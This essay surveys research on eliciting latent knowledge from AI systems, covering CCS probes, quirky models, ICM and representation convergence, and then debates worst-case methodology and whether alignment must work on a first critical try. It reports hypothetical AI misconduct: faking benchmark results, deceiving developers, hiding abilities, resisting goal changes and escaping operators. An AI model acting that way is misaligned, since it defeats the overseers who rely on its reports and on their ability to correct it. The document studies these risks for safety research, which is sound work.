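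A researcher who tries fifty variations of a method and keeps the best may have found one that just happens to suit the test. Statisticians face the same problem when they test many hypotheses on one dataset, and they respond by requiring stronger evidence for each. Researchers can do the same, or hold back some tests and never use them to choose between methods.

### Looking for truth without labels

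One line of work has gone through this loop several times. It starts with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which described ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and its own problem as an empirical one that current models could help with. The aim was to find true answers in a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it reads a text. The method used no labels, so human mistakes couldn't teach it to imitate humans.

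Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, to remove the effect of the final word itself. A *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads activations, assigns the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

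$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes one of them towards zero, so that the probe can't satisfy the first by outputting 0.5 for everything.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, even after a correction for their bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the true labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of what the probe could recover. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%. But correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the prompt may have confused the models rather than encouraged them to give false answers.

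A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the objective doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero, which is a perfect score, even though it detects only whether the question has that feature.

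The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could compute the feature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews and looked for a probe that could tell positive reviews from negative ones. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

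Real data rarely contain anything so silly, so they next added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice answering questions about the topics of texts. She dislikes capitalism, so she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given about companies, although she hadn't yet given an opinion on the text being tested. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

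Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the first Alice experiment may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt. They still expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem. Representing what many different groups believe would help a model predict internet text, and each group's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth.

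*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attempted a fix based on this diagnosis. It notes that CCS removes only the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that the next most prominent may not be knowledge. Its method sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's own average. If "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form separate clusters, this removes most of the difference between them. Canavan and colleagues later tried the method in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change their view of how hard the problem is.

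### Models that know better than they say

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a testbed for CCS and other kinds of probe in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model had to judge whether a sum was right, and in Bob's prompts it accepted a sum only if the first digit was one too high. They trained a quirky model for each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks, 96 in total.

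The most demanding test follows the loop closely. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts, where the model was truthful, then tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's prompts. A probe could have learned to track either the truth or what the model was about to say, because the two agree throughout the training data. The SmartVault has much the same ambiguity, but here the experimenters could see which of the two the probe had learned.

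They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. Setting aside two tasks where the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes, the same method recovered 92% of the gap on which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions.

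A network computes its output in a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers were more likely to report the truth than probes on the later ones, which sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on familiar questions as the best probe at any layer. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so someone could apply it without knowing where the model's output is untruthful.

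CCS did worse than the best labelled probe. It recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, and 15% when it used all the questions, as its designers intended. CCS doesn't need labels, which was supposed to let it learn from cases that people can't check, but those cases made it worse. However, it rarely switched to Bob's answers, and Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a method that uses labels but shares this tendency.

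They also tried a less demanding approach, which only flags when the model's internal computation looks unusual. Their best detectors, trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. An imperfect reporter can be similarly useful if its mistakes differ from those of the model and the human experts, because a disagreement is then a reason to look more closely.

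### Results since 2025

By 2025, methods that learn without labels had caught up with supervised training on some tasks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a dataset by itself, then trained it on those labels. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, was one of them. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels $D$ that maximizes

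$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D).$$

To compute $P(D)$, the method takes each example in turn, measures how probable the model finds its label given all the other labelled examples, and adds up the log probabilities. Labels that reflect a single concept the model understands will score well, but so will labelling everything "true". This is why the score also includes $I(D)$, the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both marked correct. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between $P(D)$ and $I(D)$. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It usually keeps a change only if the score improves.

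ICM matched training on the true labels in two tasks, checking solutions to school maths problems and recognizing common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues doubted this result, so they repeated the experiment with a copy of the data without labels, and one of them reproduced the result with separate code.

Another task was closer to the situation ELK addresses, because the model was much better at it than people. The task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time and ICM 80%, the same as training on true labels. Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels instead of human labels to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model at the time. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

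They also designed a task to make ICM fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because it finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, and the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun.

So success depends on whether truth is the most prominent concept that fits the data. Canavan and colleagues tested this on datasets where another concept might be more prominent. In one experiment, they paired a right and a wrong solution to each maths problem and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a character agreeing with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. A second dataset contained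 political statements, and the prompt asked whether each one was factually correct. The answers from all but one method matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

A third experiment tested whether methods could recognize malicious computer commands when given almost entirely safe examples, as would probably happen in real monitoring. Most did badly. The best was a probe trained instead on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. On a model with 70 billion parameters, it ranked safe commands above malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87. This supports the hope that honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones, but the same approach reached only 0.67 on a model with 8 billion parameters.

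Canavan and colleagues then tried two repairs. One combined many unsupervised probes, in case some of them tracked the truth. The other added labelled easy questions to the unsupervised objective, to rule out the wrong concepts. Both helped in some cases, and combining probes produced the one exception on the political statements, but neither was reliable. The experiments left out some important approaches, including those that retrain the model. Canavan and colleagues worry most about uses where nobody has true answers to test against, because a method could keep failing there unnoticed.

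Harris and colleagues changed the information the model gets about its training signal. In *evaluation-conditioned training*, every training prompt describes the evaluator's flaws. At deployment, the developers instead give the model a description of an evaluator with no flaws. They hope that a model that has learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator can work out what a better evaluator would want.

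In the main test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing with the user. The prompt stated $s$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so agreeing with a wrong answer sometimes scored higher than telling the truth. At test time the prompt gave $s$ as zero, a value the model had never seen in training. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. Giving each training prompt a random value of $s$ had no benefit, so the improvement came from the description of the scoring and not from the extra text.

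The average covers nine training runs, of which six learned to respond strongly to the description and three went on agreeing with users. In a second test, on political bias, the method raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8% after training on slanted articles, but the original model had scored 82.0% before that training. These are small experiments, and Harris and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. For ELK, it also matters what a model takes a flawless evaluator to be, because it could learn to answer as the best possible human would, as the improved human simulators do.

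Other recent work has moved from yes-or-no probes to reporters that answer in sentences, like the one ARC imagined. Examples include the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues and the introspection adapters from April 2026 described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Introspection adapters train a model to report the behaviours it learned from later training. The adapters also worked on models trained in very different ways from the ones used to develop them.

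### Which failures theory had predicted

ARC described the most persistent failure before any of these experiments. A probe that reports Alice's opinion closely resembles the human simulator, and the effect of a character agreeing with a wrong solution is still large in 2026.

Theorists also anticipated the flaw in CCS. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues suspected that a reporter could always find some way to cheat a set of consistency checks, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. Farquhar and colleagues later proved this for the simplest check. Their proof is short enough that someone playing the builder-breaker game in 2022 could have found it and rejected CCS without running it.

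Even the rule about layers has a theoretical counterpart. ARC compared its penalty for relying on downstream variables to attaching a reporter at every layer and preferring the earlier ones. A very similar approach worked in the quirky models, although the careful robber defeats the penalty in theory.

Other findings don't follow from any of ARC's counterexamples. CCS gave much the same answers as a standard technique that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most, so the consistency requirement in CCS apparently made little difference. In one of Canavan and colleagues' experiments, unsupervised probes did as well or better when every maths solution in the training set was wrong, although subtracting the averages should have removed the information about truth. They report this as a surprise and don't explain it.

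| Failure | Anticipated by ARC's game? | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| Probes report someone's opinion | Yes | No, although combining probes sometimes helps |
| Consistency doesn't single out truth | Yes | Partly, by adding labelled easy questions |
| Probes on late layers report what the model will say | Partly | Largely, in quirky models, by using an earlier layer |
| CCS stops working when the wording of questions varies | No | Mostly, by ending every question in the same way |
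| CCS gets worse with data from untruthful prompts | No | Avoided by training only on trusted easy cases |
| Methods are as confident about political values as about maths | No | No |

ARC's game deliberately leaves out questions without a clear right answer, so it could hardly have produced the last failure. But people will ask such questions of a reporter they rely on, and it should be able to show that it doesn't have an answer.

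Advocates of iteration can point to the work that followed the failure of CCS. By the worst-case standard, one short proof would have been enough to abandon the approach. Researchers carried on, and within three years ICM could match true labels on some tasks while still relying partly on logical consistency. A theorist can reply that ICM has the same basic weakness, as the poems about the sun show. Both points are right, and the practical question is how often truth will not be the most prominent concept in the cases that matter.

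### Letting AI run the loop

One of ARC's main arguments for working on paper was speed, but that advantage is shrinking. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results without human help. The agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is a version of the reporter's problem.

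This also supports the second hope, that AIs too weak to be very dangerous could do much of the remaining alignment research. The support is limited because experiments of this kind score the agents' methods using tasks with known answers. Solving alignment for a superintelligent AI would include questions where no such score is available.

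## Whether one imagined counterexample should rule a method out

Under the worst-case standard, a story about a predictor that nobody has built is enough to reject a method that has worked in every experiment. Whether this is sensible depends on why someone assumes the worst, and people do so for several different reasons. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, separates these reasons in a blog post, *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, which he wrote after noticing that he had been confusing two of them.

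### Adversaries and distributions

One reason to assume the worst is that something is working against you. Suppose an AI with bad aims proposes actions, and ten clever people check each one for hidden harm. Even if the checkers would miss the harm in only a tiny fraction of possible actions, the AI could still do harm, because it is searching for those actions and may need only one.

A different reason is that most of the available options are bad. Some researchers argue, for example, that training will probably produce a deceptive model because there are more ways for a model to be deceptive than to be aligned. This argument depends on how common the bad models are, not on whether any exist. As Shlegeris puts it, "SGD isn't trying to kill you", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent. If half of the models that training might find were aligned, we'd have about an even chance of getting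 an aligned one.

Training a reporter draws one from a distribution of possible reporters. Gradient descent reduces the reporter's loss, whether or not the result is a human simulator. When Christiano and colleagues introduce the human simulator, it only performs as well as the direct translator in training, and they say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. If it found the direct translator 99 times out of 100, the counterexample would still be valid, but it would matter much less.

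Some later counterexamples are stronger. If the builder penalizes complexity and the predictor is huge, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator, so training that works as intended would favour the simulator every time. The only doubt is whether real predictors resemble the one in the counterexample. If failure depends on luck in training, a developer can train ten reporters and compare them, but all ten will probably fail together if the cause is how the predictor works.

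The problem becomes adversarial when the vault's AI searches for plans that people will approve of after hearing the reporter's answers. Suppose the reporter wrongly calls a random plan safe with probability $\varepsilon$, and the search considers $N$ independent plans. The chance that at least one bad plan gets past the reporter is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N.$$

With an error rate of one in a million and ten million plans, this comes to 99.995%.

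The bad plan must also score higher than the good ones, but *My research methodology* suggests that it often would, because faked results can look better than anything the AI could really achieve. In one of Christiano's examples, people ask an AI to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. The corrupted benchmarks can then show speeds that no real cluster could physically reach.

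The same rare error may be harmless when people ask about ordinary events but disastrous when a powerful search uses the answers to pick plans. Developers could avoid much of this danger by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results. Christiano and colleagues consider this option but worry that such systems might be so effective that someone would build them anyway.

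### The cryptographer's reason

Another of Shlegeris's reasons applies even if the bad case is unlikely. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message. Usually nobody is reading the messages, but a method that withstands constant eavesdropping also works without an eavesdropper, while a method that relies on nobody listening may fail if someone does. If no method could withstand constant eavesdropping, cryptographers would have learned that people need another way to keep their messages private.

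This is close to Christiano's own reason. In *My research methodology*, he writes that an AI trained on human feedback will probably fake its results eventually, though this is far from certain and might take a long time. He wants a method that works however the facts turn out. He thinks one may exist because the failure is so different from what anyone wants. He compares the failure to a zip file that makes your computer record your keystrokes and send them to a stranger, which programmers should be able to prevent regardless of how compression works. He has no similar intuition that anyone should be able to design a bridge that stands even in the worst case.

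A commenter on the post used bridges to argue for looking at what people actually build. Most physically possible bridges would fall down immediately, but you could reliably win money by betting that newly finished ones will stay up. Someone replied that this relies on engineers who can design a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the same for AI. The disagreement is partly about whether to consider all possible designs or only those that careful people would choose. We can learn little about how many of the chosen designs would be bad from the share of bad ones among all possible designs, but it's hard to estimate that number directly before anyone knows how to choose well.

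The cryptographer's reason justifies continuing to look for a better method after someone finds a counterexample, because a method that handles the hard case should handle easier ones too. It doesn't show that the rejected method would fail in practice, or that other people should stop improving it. Shlegeris reports a similar distinction from Mary Phuong, who would ask separately when to *believe* that things will go badly and when to *focus* on the worlds where they do. A developer who has to choose a reporter next month needs to know how likely each one is to fail, which a counterexample alone doesn't show.

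Unlikely failures can still deserve attention if there are many of them. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join an AI's data-labeling team and poison the training data, but he guesses that a hundred other disasters are about as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be 63%. He also notes that extra work helps most when the outcome could go either way. People who expect alignment to go well should therefore work on cases where it is surprisingly hard, and people who expect it to go badly should work on cases where it is surprisingly easy.

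### How far-fetched a story may be

The standard depends on what "plausible" means. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked how good a failure story must be before you look for another algorithm, and Christiano's reply set a low bar.

Shah's example was iterated amplification, a method Christiano had worked on for years. People had objected early on that it would struggle with tasks such as translating between two languages using people who each know only one. Christiano later moved on because an AI may learn things its human overseers have no way to learn. Shah thought this was mostly the same objection in a clearer and more general form, and he wanted to know what had changed.

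Christiano replied that he had almost always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail. Until mid-2017 he thought something like it could work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental new ingredients. He added that there is no clear line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. So even Christiano did not drop a method at the first plausible failure story.

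Another commenter listed five standards that someone could apply to an alignment method:

| Standard | What it takes to be satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | You can tell a story about how the method works |
| Typical case | After a hard search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst case | After a hard search, you can't think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, you can't think of a logically and physically possible failure |
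| Security mindset | You can also write an argument for safety from concrete premises that are each very likely true |

The commenter took Christiano's standard to be worst-case, and pointed out that it turns into ordinary paranoia as "plausible" is defined more loosely. Christiano didn't see much difference between the two. He was happy for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible until it was obviously absurd. He saw the security mindset as a later stage, which researchers reach after failing to find a counterexample for so long that they start asking why. He expected researchers to rely more on experiments by then.

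If a counterexample only has to be loosely plausible, every method fails. Shah showed this with a story that fits any method, in which the developers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and then the circumstance arises. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody can list every circumstance. Christiano said he starts from such stories, but then tries to work out what the rule is and why it would lead to disaster, and drops the story if the details contradict each other. He can't fill in a billion parameters one by one, so after a limited number of checks he has to accept that a story is plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah said they didn't really disagree, but he didn't think he could use Christiano's method himself.

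When every algorithm looks doomed, Christiano also allows himself to assume something about the world that would make alignment possible, and to discard the stories that violate that assumption. One commenter thought that alignment researchers do this far too rarely. The commenter had designed an AI with built-in safety locks, and asked whether it would be legitimate to assume that the AI is very unlikely to mistakenly predict that its hardware will stay untouched when its own actions would remove the locks. If assumptions like this are allowed, the worst-case standard involves estimates of probability.

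Many people object that real networks don't reason like the tidy models in these stories. Christiano answers that powerful models, however messy overall, will probably take many steps that resemble logical deduction, Bayesian updating or physical modelling. He is therefore sceptical that a method which fails on simple cognition will work on complex cognition. He thinks it more likely that a method will work on simple cognition but fail on complex cognition, so he would move on to complex cases once a method had passed the simple ones.

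This argument would fail if real networks had some helpful regularity that the invented predictors lack. The most helpful regularity would be that networks learn roughly the same concepts as people, because a direct translator would then be short and easy to find. Researchers can at least partly test whether networks learn such concepts.

### Kinds of mismatch

Christiano and colleagues allow for lower-level mismatches, where a predictor models atoms, and higher-level ones, where an AI forecasts events from sociological principles. Such an AI should still predict what individuals will say, so a human simulator could use those predictions and ignore the rest.

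They call a mismatch *messy* when the AI's thinking doesn't resemble human abstractions at any level. They fear these mismatches most, and illustrate them with large language models. In 2021, researchers could recognize some of the computation inside these models, but couldn't recognize much of it. The models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet. Or they may do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation, and become harder to understand as they surpass people. It would then be unclear whether a model's words express what it has worked out or only predict what a person would say.

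Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give a more concrete example of a mess. They studied small networks that each draw a single image by computing a colour for every pixel, so what each neuron does can also be displayed as an image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred images over many generations. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the trained network was a jumble, while the Picbreeder network had built the image from fairly separate, reusable parts.

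Kumar and colleagues call this kind of jumbled internal structure a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means the network uses several disconnected mechanisms, in different contexts, for what should be one concept. "Entangled" means unrelated concepts interfere with each other, so that changing a person's hair colour in a generated image might also change the leaves in the background. If a predictor represented the diamond's location in this way, a reporter trained on clumsy thefts might learn to read only the mechanisms involved in clumsy thefts. It could then miss a sophisticated theft even if it wasn't simulating a human. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm where training examples are sparse, including at the edge of human knowledge. But theirs is a position paper about toy networks, and it is still a hypothesis that large models have the same problem.

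### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

The optimistic view is that the world favours certain concepts. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that many kinds of mind would therefore arrive at the same high-level concepts. The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is easier to measure. It predicts that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text.

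Its main test uses 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the test finds the 10 other images closest to it in a vision model's representations, and the 10 other captions closest to its caption in a language model's representations. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists. One common pair of models scores 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and in the original study the score rose with the ability of the language model.

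Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size distorts many such measures. Wider networks can look alike by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched their images, repeated the whole comparison, and counted only similarity that exceeded nearly all the shuffled results. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between language ability and a standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for the measure based on neighbours stayed near 0.85. So the representations of better models seem to be more alike in which things are close to each other, but not in how far apart they are. They consider this a refinement of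 the original hypothesis rather than a refutation.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With only 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections, so the collection's size doesn't by itself explain the drop. Agreement stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

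Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models up to a point. With 500-word captions, this agreement was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences, but only 51–58% on a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover small neighbourhoods or the whole space. Even when two representations match perfectly, the match may be hard to find. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), one method for aligning representations without paired examples struggled with recordings of two speakers reading the same sentences, although a single network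 had processed both. Comparing the representations without aligning them matched every sentence correctly, but the method on average placed about a quarter of the candidates closer than the correct one.

All these studies compare networks with each other, but the ontology problem concerns networks and people. The results make it more likely that a predictor has something close to our broad category of diamonds. They are less reassuring about the fine distinctions that may be needed to tell a real diamond from a perfect fake.

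### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Chess allows a more direct comparison with people. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without seeing any human games or being rewarded for resembling people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can still be read accurately from its activations. This is some of the better evidence for natural abstractions.

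Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people *don't* have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. For each concept, they looked for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries such that

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations in the better and worse lines.

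They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't already know it and could learn it from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them consistently better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

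| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently failed to learn. It involved valuing space and active pieces above material, and in a later puzzle the player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it.

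Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they learned from the first puzzles to expect strange moves, and there was no control group to rule this out. The filters also favoured concepts that could be taught, and the search could find only those that correspond to a single direction in the activations. The study is therefore good evidence that humans can learn some superhuman concepts, but it doesn't measure what share they can learn. Even the researchers found it hard to say in words what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

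### What this implies for stronger models

AlphaZero is useful evidence because it already plays better than any person. But it shares the most basic ontology of chess with us by design, since its input consists of pieces on a board and its programmers gave it the rules. Researchers can therefore study what it knows about bishops without first finding out which of its variables represent them, as they would have to do with a predictor that learns from raw footage.

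Trends across models may also stop. Huh and colleagues found a relationship between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this relationship on newer language models. It partly held when ability was measured by benchmarks of language prediction and common sense. When ability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the relationship predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing their average agreement would have.

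Repeated experiments can put a limit on how often a method fails, but only for models similar to the ones tested. If 300 independent training runs all produce an honest reporter, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such runs would produce a dishonest one. A builder could fairly use this result to argue that a counterexample is implausible for predictors of that kind. But the breaker can still describe a stronger predictor that represents the world in some new way, which none of the 300 runs would have tested.

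## Whether failures can be corrected once AI is dangerous

A developer whose reporter fails on a new kind of predictor would normally study the failure, change the method and try again. Critics of iteration think this stops working at some level of capability, because the first serious failure there would also be the last. Their argument has three premises:

1. Beyond some level of capability, nobody can undo a failure.
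2. People can therefore test their methods safely only below that level.
3. A method that works below that level may stop working above it.

If all three are true, the first use of a method above that level has to succeed, and no earlier test can guarantee that it will. The *dangerous regime* is the range of capability in which one failure could be irreversible.

### The first critical try

The version of the argument that led Christiano and colleagues to their worst-case standard depends mainly on time. A method that relies on AIs being unable to outsmart people may fail very quickly once AIs are superhuman in a few key areas, and researchers may get no clear warning until the danger is close. This would be a problem even if nobody died, as long as stronger AIs arrived faster than anyone could find a new method.

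Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is more drastic. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied alignment for two decades. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that an unaligned AI in the dangerous regime would kill everyone, so people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He thinks they could solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He would accept a powerful, useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for certainty. A breaker in ARC's game needs only one plausible failure, whereas Yudkowsky thinks failure is by far the most likely result.

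An AI could also make a failure permanent by resisting correction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) explains that an AI will usually make less progress toward its goal if people give it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. A powerful enough AI may succeed in preventing it.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect surprises once AI is dangerous. A more capable AI has options that a weaker one lacks, such as a real chance to escape and replace its operators, and nobody can observe what an AI does with an option it doesn't have. Patched problems may also come back. One of the problems he expects is that an AI will behave well to deceive its developers. Knowing nothing else about when this will start, we might guess that it comes about halfway through the sequence of problems, in which case around half of them would appear only after AIs had begun to deceive people.

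Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they could foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arise, but he doubts that they can do all of this. He also expects many safeguards to fail at about the same time, and compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and for a long time people's behaviour did this well enough. Then technology, including contraception, advanced in one very fast burst, and many of the things people wanted stopped helping to spread their genes at about the same time.

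Ontology identification would have to work the first time. According to Yudkowsky, nobody has a general way to use rewards and sensor data to make an AI's goals refer to particular things in the world. For example, nobody knows what a webcam would have to show to guarantee that the people outside its view are safe.

A cautious developer might decide to keep its AI below the level at which it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky replies that others would not. He guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five more will be able to. MIRI's *The Problem* calls for governments to intervene aggressively to stop the technology's development.

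The objection to iteration isn't automatically an argument for theory, because a method designed on paper would also have to work the first time. Its designers might have made a mistake that a test would have caught.

### What people can learn before then

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 points of agreement. He agrees that AIs could deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, that this might look like an abrupt coup, and that there may not be much time between weak AI and very strong AI. He also agrees that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. In most fields, a failed product forces engineers to find out what went wrong, but AI products may work well until it is too late, so people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions.

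Christiano first objects that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can already tell whether they are making progress by using small models of alignment failures, standards for understanding networks that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions that they can't yet answer. But nothing forces them to solve the problem or shows them clearly which of their small models resemble real alignment failures. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has much less effect on the scientific one.

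Even *AGI Ruin* accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker AIs. The remaining disagreement is about how much of that information will still apply once AI is dangerous.

Christiano expects a good deal to carry over from weaker AIs to stronger ones because developers can keep training an AI for alignment as its intelligence gradually increases. He sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require a method to handle a jump from low intelligence to high. He also expects early warnings, because before an AI can do something extraordinary, earlier ones will have done something slightly less extraordinary. Training constantly rewards AIs for doing impressive things, so it selects against any AI that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to cause trouble.

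Christiano prefers to compare training to animal breeding rather than to natural selection, because developers can choose what to select for. If the smartest of the friendly people alive at any time carefully bred humans for friendliness, he thinks this might plausibly fail only once humans were far more capable than people are today.

He points out that researchers can study deception in advance. If they can't solve it, alignment fails regardless of what other problems remain, but if they can, they can go on to study those problems. He also expects AIs to become useful for alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous. An AI that could double the pace of AI research could probably greatly speed up alignment research too.

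Yudkowsky expects AIs to understand many things that people don't, but Christiano thinks this is very unclear. AIs might understand much the same things as people but slightly better, or think no better but much faster. Either would make a severe ontology mismatch less likely. Christiano still spends his research time on cases where almost everything goes wrong. This is compatible with expecting gradual progress, because the research is useful if that expectation is wrong.

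### What gradualism assumes

*Gradualism* is the view that AI capabilities rise in steps small enough that the lessons of one step apply to the next. Some large AI companies openly rely on it in their safety plans.

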